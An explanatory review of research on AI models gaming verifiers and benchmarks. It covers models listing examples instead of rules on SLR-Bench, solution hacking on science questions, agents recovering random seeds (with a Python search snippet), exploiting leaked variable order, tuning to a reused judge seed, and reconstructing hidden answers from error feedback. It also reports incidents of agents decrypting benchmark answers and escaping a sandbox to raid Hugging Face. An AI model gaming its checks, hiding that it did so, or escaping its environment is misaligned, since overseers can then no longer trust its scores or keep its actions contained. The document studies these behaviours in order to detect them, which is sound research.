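In SLR-Bench, which Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*, a model must write the rule behind each puzzle as a short logic program, whereas an ARC puzzle requires only the right grid. A generator builds each SLR-Bench puzzle from a hidden rule. But several models answered many of the harder puzzles by listing the examples that had the right label. A verifier that checks only those examples accepts such a list, so the models were exploiting a gap in the verifier rather than a regularity in the generator. Nearly all the lists came from one company's models.

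### How the generator makes a puzzle

Each puzzle describes several trains, half of them eastbound and half westbound. A train has one or more cars, and each car has properties such as colour, length and wall type. The task is to find a rule that separates the two groups, for example "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

The generator picks the hidden rule first. It then creates random trains one at a time, applies the rule to find each train's direction, and keeps the train if the puzzle still needs one going that way. The 20 difficulty levels run from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five. From level 6 up, a language model writes 30% of the rules, which allows more complicated ones, such as "the train has more green cars than yellow cars".

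In the first five levels, the generator makes each westbound train by copying an eastbound one and changing only the facts that matter to the rule. A model could exploit this by looking for the difference between two nearly identical trains, without considering other rules. Llama models solved 30.0% of the puzzles at level 5 but 20.5% at level 6, where the generator stops copying. Helff, Omar and colleagues attribute the drop to this change. But level 6 also introduces the rules written by a language model, which are much harder, so we can't tell how much the copying helped.

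The same generator supplies training puzzles, and none of their rules reappear in the test. After training on these puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B solved 54% of the test puzzles about trains at levels 6 to 10, up from 7%. It also improved from 10.3% to 42.3% on puzzles about houses, which use a different vocabulary, so it had learned more than facts about trains. Qwen3-8B gained 29 points on the puzzles about trains at the same levels but only 2.7 on the puzzles about houses.

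### A rule and a list

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, illustrate the problem with a puzzle that has just two trains. In the programming language Prolog, it looks like this:

```prolog
eastbound(train0).    has_car(train0, car0).    car_color(car0, red).
westbound(train1).    has_car(train1, car1).    car_color(car1, blue).
```

Here are two possible answers:

```prolog
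% A rule
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

% A listing
eastbound(train0).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any object. The rule makes any train with a red car eastbound. The listing makes `train0` eastbound without any condition. As in SimpleLogic, anything a program can't prove counts as false, so neither answer makes `train1` eastbound.

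The simplest verifier runs the model's program and checks that it proves every eastbound train in the puzzle and no westbound one. Both answers pass. The verifier can't just compare an answer with the hidden rule, because other rules may explain the examples equally well. For example, "The train has no blue car" also fits the two trains above. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) states that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs, which give different results on other inputs.

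Every task that checks a program on known cases has this weakness, because the program can store the expected results instead of computing them. In the ARC programming contest, 100,000 examples and a prize for short programs made that impractical. The hardest SLR-Bench puzzles have only 16 eastbound trains, whose names fit in a few lines.

Helff and colleagues found models listing the examples in two ways. In one puzzle, GPT-5 mini named the eastbound trains one by one, ignoring the instruction to write a single rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body.` with as few conditions as possible. In another, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has `car0_1`, or another named car, and so on up to `car10_1`. Each car belongs to one train, so this is also a list of trains, but it looks like a rule.

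Helff and colleagues find the second form particularly worrying and suggest that training may be pushing models to conceal their exploits. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires an answer in the form of a rule, so a model that had only a list would have to write it as a rule to comply.

### Renaming the trains

To detect both forms, Helff and colleagues use isomorphic perturbation testing. "Isomorphic" means that the altered puzzle has exactly the same structure as the original. The test has four steps:

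1. The model reads the original puzzle and writes its program.
2. The evaluator runs the program on the original puzzle.
3. The evaluator gives every train and car a new name throughout the puzzle, but leaves colours, lengths and other properties alone. In the example, `train0` and `car0` become `t1` and `c1`, and `train1` and `car1` become `t2` and `c2`.
4. The evaluator runs the same program, without any changes, on the renamed puzzle.

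The two answers above give these results:

| Train | Correct result | The rule | The listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `train0` | eastbound | eastbound | eastbound |
| `train1` | not eastbound | not eastbound | not eastbound |
| `t1`, formerly `train0` | eastbound | eastbound | **not eastbound** |
| `t2`, formerly `train1` | not eastbound | not eastbound | not eastbound |

The rule still works because `t1` has a red car. The listing fails because it mentions only `train0`, which no longer exists. GPT-5's disguised list would fail too, since the cars also have new names. A program that passes step 2 and fails step 4 must depend on the names. The renaming happens after the model answers, so the model can't write the new names into its program, even if it predicts the renaming.

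The method needs only the model's final answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. But it can miss programs that describe the examples one at a time without naming them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a short red car with a railing, or a long blue car with three wheels, or …". Such a program passes whatever the trains are named, but may still fail on new trains. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested models on similar puzzles and found that compact formulas did far better on new cases than bloated ones.

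An evaluator could catch these programs by having the generator make more trains and label them with the hidden rule, but this would also fail some sensible answers. For example, "has a red car" and "has no blue car" both fit the two-train puzzle, but they give different labels to a train whose only car is green, and the puzzle doesn't determine which label is right.

### Which models gave listings

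Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles to each of 14 models, and tested one of them, GPT-5 mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. Eight of the models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, had no RLVR training as far as the researchers knew, and none of these eight answered by listing the examples. The classification of OpenAI's models as trained with or without RLVR is an assumption.

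The other models gave 40 listings at levels 1 to 10 and 458 at levels 11 to 20. GPT-5 mini gave none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 in the paper's detailed results). Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR give listings, and that they do so more often on harder puzzles and when they reason for longer.

The link with difficulty is solid. Even without GPT-5 nano, a small model that produced 368 of the listings, there are only four at the easier levels and 128 at the harder ones. The other two conclusions look weaker given the results for 56 models and effort settings on AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which the same group at the Technical University of Darmstadt maintains. Thirty of these gave no listings, including reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, a kind of model that developers usually train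 with RLVR. OpenAI's models, including the open GPT-OSS models, produced 1,111 of the leaderboard's 1,143 listings. RLVR alone evidently doesn't cause the behaviour. The cause is probably something more specific to how OpenAI trained some of its models, and the absence of listings from the newer GPT-5.4 Mini suggests that OpenAI may have removed it.

More reasoning effort didn't always lead to more listings. GPT-5 nano gave 70 at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, and the larger GPT-OSS model gave 4, 57 and 11 at the same settings.

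The table shows results for the 250 puzzles at levels 16 to 20. A puzzle counts as solved only if the program still works after the renaming. The last column gives listings as a share of the puzzles the model didn't solve.

| Model | Solved | Listings | Share of unsolved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 54% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 42% |
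| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 9% |
| o3 mini | 10% | 102 | 45% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano, medium effort | 3% | 184 | 76% |

With a verifier that accepted listings, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% on these puzzles, well ahead of GPT-5. Helff, Omar and colleagues can't have counted its listings as correct in their published SLR-Bench scores, because it scored 2% there. According to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, a page where anyone can test a program, the dataset now includes both verifiers.

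### Training with two different verifiers

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on SLR-Bench to find out whether a weak verifier can teach a model to list the examples. Both copies were trained with the same RLVR procedure for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded for passing the check on the original examples, and the other for passing the check after renaming. The researchers recorded how each copy would have scored under both checks, out of 10.

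For the copy rewarded on the original examples, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original examples kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, so a good part of the model's reward came from answers that depended on names. For the copy rewarded after renaming, the gap stayed close to zero throughout.

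The runs differed only in the verifier, so this is strong evidence that training with a verifier that only checks the examples can teach a model to list them. But there was only one run of each kind, with a fairly small model. The runs also don't show where GPT-5 nano or o3 mini learned to list examples, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it trained them on tasks with a similar weakness.

Of the two 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo, Olmo 3 gave no listings, while Olmo 3.1, which had more RLVR training, gave 13 in 1,000 answers. Helff and colleagues read this as a sign that longer training reinforces the shortcut. But Olmo 3.1 was also worse at the puzzles, solving 81% at the five easiest levels against 99% for Olmo 3. The listings are so few that they may be a side effect of whatever caused that decline.

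### Exploit or fallback?

Listing the examples requires no knowledge of the generator. It works regardless of the rule, the seed or how the trains were made, and it would work equally well on puzzles written by hand. The model needs only the labels printed in the prompt and a verifier that accepts them. The study covers only one kind of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the same happens in other areas, such as mathematics.

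The reason a model lists the examples is less clear. It might have learned that verifiers accept listings and give one for that reason, or it might search for a rule, fail, and write down the only true statement it has. Helff and colleagues suggest a mixture, in which smaller models have a weaker grasp of the task and slip into listing, while larger ones use it as "a deliberate fallback" when a puzzle is too hard.

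The results are consistent with models listing the examples as some kind of fallback. GPT-5 mini solved every puzzle at the five easiest levels and never listed the examples there. *ReaComp* (2026) describes a program that searches systematically for rules and solves 30% to 50% of the puzzles at levels 16 to 20, so the models that listed examples had often missed a rule that could be found.

But failure alone doesn't explain why models list the examples. At low effort, GPT-5 mini failed on 92% of the hardest puzzles and never listed the examples. At high effort it failed on 56%, and 42% of those failures were listings. Perhaps a model with little time to reason submits the first plausible rule, while one with more time can check the rule against every train, see that it fails and switch to a listing that fits. That would explain the pattern without any intention to deceive the verifier, but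 not why Gemini 3 Flash, which failed on 46% of the same puzzles, never listed the examples.

Reading the models' reasoning might settle the question. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its commercial models, but Olmo 3.1 and GPT-OSS are open, so anyone can run them and read what they write before they list the examples. Another approach would be to let models answer, without penalty, that they found no rule. SLR-Bench gives no credit for that answer, so a model loses nothing by submitting a list. If a model stopped listing under the new scoring, it was probably stuck, whereas continuing to list would suggest a learned exploit.

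### Right answers by the wrong method in science

Ren, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) have tried something similar on science questions. Their paper, *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studies what they call solution hacking, in which a model reaches the correct answer but replaces the essential step with a guess, a search or something it remembers. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt from data that included its metal content, 81% by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, checked that this contains 81% thallium, and stopped without ruling out the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%).

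A panel of three AI models judged the solutions and found shortcuts in 2.2% of those to easy problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad-level problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. These rates include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. Among correct answers to the two harder groups of problems, the share with shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0%.

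What counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of opinion. In Ren and colleagues' main example, a model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimates that they are near 200,162, tests the odd numbers around there and finds six that work. The researchers count this as a hack because the problem was supposed to test number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves that the answer is right. The SLR-Bench case is clearer, because nobody would count a list of trains as a rule.

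The panel also makes many mistakes. It agreed with subject experts on 75.4% of 300 solutions, missing 39% of the shortcuts they found and wrongly flagging 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel misses shortcuts. But with these error rates, it would report too many shortcuts whenever the true rate was below about 30%, because false alarms would outnumber misses. The error rates can't be the same everywhere, since the panel flagged so few of the easy problems, so it is hard to say whether the published figures are too high or too low.

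As on SLR-Bench, shortcuts are more common on harder problems. Some solutions include an explicit change of plan. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer and checking it. Weaker models also took shortcuts more often on problems they couldn't solve properly.

Ren and colleagues then told three models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to reply that they could not solve a problem rigorously. The table compares the ordinary prompt with the strictest of four versions, in percent of all problems:

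| | Ordinary prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41.5 | 33.3 |
| Correct answer without a shortcut | 34.7 | 31.3 |
| Shortcut, whether or not the answer was correct | 22.3 | 6.9 |
| Declined to answer | 0.0 | 22.5 |

Shortcuts fell by more than two thirds, mostly because the models gave up instead. This suggests that many of the shortcuts were fallbacks, which the models dropped once they had another option. The prompt also lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Of that drop, 3.4 points were lost correct answers that had not used a shortcut, apparently because the models became too cautious to attempt some problems they could solve.

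Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR is responsible for the shortcuts. If training rewards only the final answer, guessing and checking is always at least as good as giving up. They didn't test this, and some of their results don't fit it well. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, took shortcuts more often than any other model. The rate fell in later versions of GPT and Gemini, from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

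## Agents that recover the random seed or the hidden ordering

The models that listed trains in SLR-Bench learned nothing about the generator, but an agent can learn more. An agent is a model that works on a task in many steps. It can run programs, read files and often see its score as it goes, so it can study the program behind a test as well as answer the questions. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent that found a random seed and another that exploited the order in which a generator listed its variables. These cases come closest to reverse-engineering in the strict sense, but the researchers set them up deliberately to probe for such exploits. When they audited ordinary runs, they found very few generator exploits.

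### Finding a seed by trial and error

In the seed case, the agent had to write a program that does well at a bandit task. In each round, the program sees a list of numbers called the context, which might describe a visitor to a website. It then chooses one of several options, called arms, such as different advertisements, and receives a reward that depends on the context and on hidden parameters. A good program tries each arm often enough to learn when it gives high rewards, but mostly picks the one that looks best so far.

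The seed, which fixed the hidden parameters, was a visible setting on the command line. One agent wrote the number 42, a favourite seed among programmers, into its program. Another tried about 200,000 seeds, rebuilding the first context from each and comparing it with the one it had received. A match to within 10<sup>−12</sup> on every number identified the seed. The agent could then calculate the hidden parameters and choose the best arm in every round. Its program scored a perfect 1.0 on this task, while a program that didn't exploit the seed scored about 0.4.

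Here is a simplified illustration of such a search in Python:

```python
def recover_arms(first_context):
    for seed in range(200_000):
        rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
        arms = rng.normal(size=(ARMS, DIM))   # hidden parameters
        context = rng.normal(size=DIM)        # first thing the agent sees
        if np.allclose(context, first_context, rtol=0, atol=1e-12):
            return arms
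```

A wrong seed would almost never pass the comparison. If the first number in the context could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a wrong seed would match it this closely about twice in a trillion tries. Even using only that number, a search through 200,000 seeds would produce a false match less than once in two million searches.

The agent's program opened no private files, and Shao and colleagues note that it reads like a strong bandit algorithm. To spot the exploit, a reviewer would have to notice that the program starts a random number generator 200,000 times and understand why. The paper doesn't explain why this agent searched for a seed that was already visible. It may have done so in case the final test used a different seed.

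### What a seed search needs

Whether a search is practical depends mostly on how many seeds are possible. The table is based on a million tries a second, which is realistic if each try only starts the random number generator and draws a few numbers.

| Possible seeds | How many | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| The range searched in the bandit task | about 200,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| 32-bit | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
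| 64-bit | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 585,000 years |
| 128-bit | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | about 10<sup>25</sup> years |

On average, a search finds the seed halfway through. A thousand computers would try every 32-bit seed in about four seconds, but would need 10<sup>22</sup> years to try every 128-bit seed. A slow generator also gives some protection. If it took a thousandth of a second to produce enough of an instance to compare, one computer would need 50 days to try every 32-bit seed.

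These times apply only if the evaluator picked the seed at random from the whole range. A 128-bit seed gives no protection if someone types in 42. Some programs use the current time in seconds as their seed, and a year has only about 31.5 million seconds. An agent that knew which year the evaluator ran such a program could try every possible seed in about half a minute.

The agent also needs the generator's code, because it must repeat every random draw in the right order. Predicting the numbers without the code is a different and usually harder problem. The agent must also be able to run programs. Just starting Python's standard random number generator takes more than 600 multiplications of large numbers for each seed, so a model that can only write text can't realistically check thousands of seeds.

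To recover the seed, an agent also needs an observation with enough detail to tell the possible seeds apart. A yes/no answer rules out only about half of them, so identifying a 32-bit seed would take at least 32 such answers. The numbers in one question about Sophie's toys, from the GSM-Symbolic template, have almost 99 million possible combinations, so seeing them would cut the 4.3 billion possible seeds to about 44.

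Even then, the seed helps an agent only if it reveals something that the question doesn't. It wouldn't help with Sophie's problem, because the question already contains every number needed for the answer. It would help in a bandit task, where the agent is being tested on whether it can find the hidden values. SLR-Bench would also be vulnerable, at least on puzzles whose rules the program draws at random, because the seed would reveal the rule. An agent that submitted this rule would also pass the check that renames the trains.

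### When the order of the variables gives away the causes

The second probe used a causal discovery task, in which the solver works out from data which variables cause which. Suppose rain raises a river and the river floods a road. All three are correlated, but once we know the river's level, knowing about the rain doesn't help us predict whether the road is flooded. We would see the same pattern if the flood raised the river and the river caused the rain, or if the river caused both. We can rule out those explanations because we already know that the river doesn't cause the rain. In a generated task, the variables may be only numbered columns, so the solver has to look for subtler evidence of direction, and sometimes the data contain none.

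The generator in the probe listed every cause before its effects. The agent wrote a program that allowed only earlier variables to cause later ones. If the columns in the river example came in the order rain, river, road, this would leave only the correct explanation. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and the order determines the direction of any arrow within a pair. The program still has to find which pairs have an arrow, but ordinary regression can help with that.

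The agent's score rose from 0.018 to 0.639 in a single step. Shao and colleagues treat the difference, 0.621, as the amount by which the leaked order inflated the score. This may overstate the inflation, because 0.018 is close to zero and a better method that didn't use the leaked order might have scored well above it.

This exploit uses a surface regularity, like the number of rules in SimpleLogic, and doesn't need the seed, the generator's code or a long search. It would work on every dataset from the generator until someone shuffled the columns. But it is less clear here than in the bandit search that the agent had discovered anything. Restricting the possible causes is a normal step in causal discovery, and the agent may have guessed this restriction and kept it because the score jumped. The bandit search can't be explained that way, because comparing 200,000 seeds is deliberate.

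Shao and colleagues call both cases "constructed adversarial probes". They included the cases because ordinary runs rarely produce such exploits, and they don't use them to estimate how often agents behave this way. The paper doesn't include the agents' instructions, so the probes show what an agent can do but not whether it would do so without being told to.

### A walking robot tuned to one course

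Similar exploits turned up while ByteDance developers were building *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 134 tasks that each give an agent at least 12 hours. In one task, the agent writes a controller for a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross an obstacle course determined by the seed. At first, the judge, a separate program that scores submissions, tested every controller with the same seed, and therefore on the same course.

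One run scored 301.5 on the judge's course, where 300 is the usual mark for success, but averaged about 12 across 100 other episodes. Its controller had been fitted to that one course and could hardly walk on the others.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as agents inferring the reused seed and optimising for it. But an agent can optimise for a reused seed without knowing it, by submitting a controller, checking the score and keeping whatever changes raise it. In another run, an agent used the judge's formula directly to search for a small hand-written controller. A 128-bit seed would not have helped here, because the agent can tune its controller to any course the judge keeps reusing.

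Reusing inputs also spoils tests of speed. In another of their constructed probes, Shao and colleagues had an agent write a routine. The test software ran the routine several times to warm up, then timed it on the same inputs. The routine stored its results during the warm-up, so the software timed only the lookup, which took about 0.009 milliseconds.

An agent playing the dungeon game NetHack in EdgeBench removed a fixed seed from its program to make its results vary more, having realised that this improved its chances of a lucky score. Over 311 submissions, its average score was 484 and its best was 1,501. If an evaluator reports the best score, an agent can raise it by playing many times without playing any better.

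Feedback can reveal hidden answers even when the seed stays secret. In a fluid dynamics task, the judge returned the size of the error for each test case. If a guess of 0 has an error of 3, the right answer is either 3 or −3. A second guess of 1 then has an error of 2 if the answer is 3, or 4 if it is −3. An agent used errors like these over more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden values and put them in a table. The table scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

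These runs also come from task development and deliberate stress tests. Zhu and colleagues present them as diagnostics rather than official results for any model, and they revised or dropped the affected tasks. For tasks with random variation, such as the robot's course, they switched to several hidden seeds.

### How often agents exploit a generator unprompted

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces (records of what an agent did) from ordinary runs on 15 benchmarks. Their method, HackDetect, picks out suspicious passages, then uses GPT-5.5 to judge whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the result received credit. An exposed file doesn't make a score misleading if the agent never opened it, or read it but didn't use it.

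The researchers classify 352 misleading traces by what the benchmark had exposed:

| What the benchmark exposed | Misleading traces |
|---|---|
| A published answer or solution | 303 |
| Hidden files or settings | 36 |
| A regularity in the generator | 7 |
| A weakness in the scoring | 6 |
| Feedback that revealed the answers | 0 |

Typically, an agent took a shortcut by searching the web for the research paper behind a question and copying its solution. Most of the agents' shortcuts had nothing to do with generators.

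The paper doesn't describe the seven generator cases. Its totals suggest that they came from four benchmarks with 557 traces between them, so about 1.3% of those traces would be generator cases. Three of the four benchmarks consist of programming tasks, so the regularity may have had nothing to do with random numbers.

Two other results also point to a low rate. None of the 139 traces from MLS-Bench Lite was positive, although Shao and colleagues built their bandit and causal-discovery probes on MLS-Bench tasks. In AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, only one task exposed its generator. The task is to write a fast text-search program, and it reveals the fixed shape of the documents and how the reference solution organises its index. The agent's program was consistent with honest work, so this was an opportunity rather than a proven exploit.

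AutoLab's overall figure needs the same caution. Shao and colleagues report "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of its tasks, but this includes tasks where the agent ignored the shortcut. In one such task, the software produces 50 million numbers from a fixed seed and times the agent's sorting program on the same numbers five times. The agent could have saved the sorted result after the first trial, but it wrote a genuine sorting program.

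The judge may have missed some generator exploits. On 53 hand-labelled traces, it found 29 of the 38 real cases (76% recall) and raised two false alarms (94% precision). It also agreed with people on all 21 traces sampled from MLS-Bench. But the 53 traces tested whether it could spot solutions copied from published papers, which leave an obvious trail of searches and downloads. Shao and colleagues rate generator exploits as the hardest kind to detect, so the judge's recall for these is probably lower. There are only seven findings, so a couple of false alarms would also matter.

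The audit also covers few models. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 produced the 494 traces from Frontier Science, a benchmark of research questions. Claude Opus 4.8 was the default model for all the other traces, so the low rate is mostly a finding about that model.

In one ordinary run, Opus 4.8 worked out how its test operated. The task was based on Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The test ran 100 rounds in a row against each opponent and let warriors keep some memory between rounds. The agent noticed this and wrote a warrior that tried two strategies in the early rounds, then stayed with the one that won more often. Shao and colleagues count this as an exploit because the task was to design a single robust warrior. But memory between rounds is an established feature of Core War. Human players have long written warriors that use it to switch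 strategies, and many of them would call this good play.

### Reading a label or searching for a seed

Agents use hidden information much more often when they don't have to search for it. In *CausalGame* (2026), agents investigate simulated situations and try to work out what causes what. When an agent asked the simulator which actions were available, the reply included the name of the experiment, which revealed the type of situation. Thirteen models repeated this hidden name in their final reports, in 20% (Grok-4.20) to 62% (GLM-5.1) of trials, and stronger models generally did so more often.

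These percentages don't measure how often agents got the answer from the name, because an agent could mention the name and still do the experiments properly. In at least one session, the agent's notes show that it identified the trap in the task from the name alone. The strongest coding agent in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also often probed the simulator's web interface instead of investigating the causes. The researchers have since hidden the name and blocked access to the simulator's administrative pages.

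*CausalGame* and the audit by Shao and colleagues used different models and tasks, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Part of the difference, though, is probably that searching for a seed takes more effort than noticing a revealing label. The agent must suspect that the seed is recoverable, write the search and know what to do with the result.

A broader study, *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gave 17 models one attempt at each of 38 tasks, with instructions that neither asked for cheating nor forbade it. The models exploited the evaluation in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, but in only 2.9% of attempts at tasks that required a specific working program. Common methods included training on the test's answers and designing one's own evaluation. These methods are simpler than recovering a seed, so the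 30.5% is not an estimate of how often agents would try to recover one.

Huang, Xu and colleagues could identify when the cheating began in 51 runs, and the median starting point was 71% of the way through. That fits the idea that agents cheat as a fallback, as with the SLR-Bench listings, though an agent may also need that long to find a weakness. In 27 of the runs, the agent began cheating after noticing something such as exposed test labels or a lenient scoring rule.

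### Incidents reported by developers and testers

In 2026, developers and outside testers reported other attempts to get around a test. The closest to a seed search happened on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts, with the answers stored in encrypted form. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's report, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking without being told, then decrypted the answers. One such run used about 40.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), 38 times the median. Unintended solutions occurred in 0.24% of cases with a single agent and 0.87% with several agents working together.

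Like the bandit agent, the model on BrowseComp identified the source of its questions and then ran code to recover something hidden, although there was no seed to find because BrowseComp's questions don't come from a random generator. It had not been prompted to look for exploits, so the behaviour seen in constructed probes can also occur when researchers don't provoke it, even if it is rare.

Opus 4.8, which produced most of Shao and colleagues' traces, has shown a milder form of the same attention to how it is graded. *Deconstruct* (2026), a commentary on the model's system card (the developer's published safety report), quotes Anthropic's finding that the model sometimes chose what to submit "based on a guess about what a hidden test would catch". These guesses are about the verifier, not the generator. *Reward Hacking* summarises two new exploits that Anthropic found when testing Claude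 Mythos Preview. The model moved work into a function that ran outside the timed part of a speed test, and it trained a forecasting model on the grader's own test data.

Other agents tried to find hidden tests and stored answers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In July, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

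Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan tested them on 25 scenarios in which an agent could fool the scoring or cross a boundary instead of doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. These scenarios don't measure seed recovery, but differences this large make an audit that relied mainly on Opus 4.8 a poor guide to how often other models would exploit a generator.

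## Networks trained to predict pseudo-random numbers

The agent in the bandit task could reproduce the hidden random numbers because it had the generator's code and only a small range of seeds to try. Working out the rule from the numbers alone is harder. Researchers have trained small networks to do this for several simple pseudo-random number generators, though the networks need far more training and far more numbers than a person who knows the algebra.

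### Recovering a simple generator by hand

A linear congruential generator (LCG) makes each number from the one before it:

*x*(*t*+1) = *a*·*x*(*t*) + *c* mod *m*

"Mod *m*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *m*, so every number lies between 0 and *m* − 1. The values of *a*, *c* and *m* stay fixed, and the first number is the seed.

Suppose we know *m* is 31 and we see 7, 26, 21, 6. Subtracting each number from the next removes *c*, so each difference is *a* times the previous difference, mod 31. The first two differences are 19 and −5. Adding 31 to −5 gives 26, so 19*a* must leave a remainder of 26 when divided by 31. Since 19 × 3 = 57 = 31 + 26, *a* is 3. The number after 7 is 26, and 3 × 7 = 21, so *c* is 26 − 21 = 5. The rule correctly turns 21 into 6, because 3 × 21 + 5 = 68, which leaves a remainder of 6. The next number will be 3 × 6 + 5 = 23.

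We needed only three numbers to find *a* and *c*, and used the fourth as a check. A contestant in a puzzle described on CTFtime, a website about hacking competitions, saw ten integers and no code, guessed that they came from an LCG, and set out the same algebra.

We can also find *m*. The third difference is −15, and 19 × (−15) − (−5)² = −310. This must be a multiple of *m*, because each difference is *a* times the one before, mod *m*. The sequence contains 26, so *m* must be larger than 26, which means it is 31, 62, 155 or 310. Later numbers give more multiples of *m* and soon rule out the wrong values.

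### How a trained network predicts an LCG

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, only on LCG sequences. They then gave each network the start of a new sequence, with values of *a* and *c* that weren't used in training, and had it predict what came next.

In the easier version, *m* was the same in training and testing. A two-layer network succeeded with *m* as large as 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion). It trained on 1,048,576 sequences of 512 numbers, which took 22 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips. With *m* this large, only one of five training runs reached 100% accuracy and stayed there.

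The networks use a weakness of LCGs that is easy to see in a small example. With *m* = 16, *a* = 5 and *c* = 3, the sequence starting from 7 is:

```
7  6  1  8  11  10  5  12  15  14  9  0  3  2  13  4
```

The whole sequence repeats only after 16 numbers, but odd and even numbers alternate. The remainders after dividing by 4 go 3, 2, 1, 0 and repeat, and the remainders after dividing by 8 repeat every eight numbers. In binary, these remainders are the last two and last three digits. To predict the ninth number, we can copy the last three binary digits of the number eight places earlier, leaving only the first digit to work out.

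Tao and colleagues found that a one-layer network trained with *m* = 2048 did much the same. At each point, it relied most on an earlier number whose distance back was a power of two (2, 4, 8 and so on), using the longest such distance available. Its accuracy jumped each time a longer one became available. When the researchers blocked all but the strongest links to earlier numbers, the network could still copy the lowest digits but could no longer predict the higher ones.

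The network had thus learned a real property of LCGs, but its method was less efficient than the algebra. The number of terms it needs to predict perfectly grows roughly as the fourth root of *m*, so it doubles when *m* is 16 times larger. The algebra needs three terms however large *m* is, at least for the full-length sequences in these tests.

In the harder version, *m* was also new to the network. Tao and colleagues trained a six-layer network with about 76 million parameters on 4.2 million sequences, using 32,768 different values of *m*. It succeeded on unfamiliar values up to 2<sup>16</sup>, but success here meant 60% accuracy.

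The researchers examined how this works in a smaller network. One part of it picked out the largest numbers so far, which gives a slightly low estimate of *m* because every number in the sequence is below *m*. When *m* was 2048, this part's output corresponded most closely to 2033. When the researchers replaced that output with one from a sequence where *m* was 1024, the network often predicted numbers below 1024. They suggest, but have not confirmed, that later layers correct the estimate using the repeating digits. If the last five binary digits repeat as expected, *m* should be a multiple of 32, and the nearest one to 2033 is 2048.

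### Generators that scramble their output

Permuted congruential generators (PCGs) hide the repeating digits. One of them is the default in NumPy, a popular Python library for numerical work. A PCG runs an LCG internally but outputs only a scrambled part of each number, so an observer never sees the full internal state. In one variant with a 16-digit binary state, the scrambling works like this:

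1. Split the state into two halves, such as 01100101 and 00110110.
2. Compare the halves digit by digit and write 1 wherever they differ, which gives 01010011.
3. Read the first three digits of the state, 011, as the number 3, and move the last three digits of the result to the front. This gives 01101010, or 106.

Exactly 256 different states produce the output 106, so a single output leaves the state uncertain.

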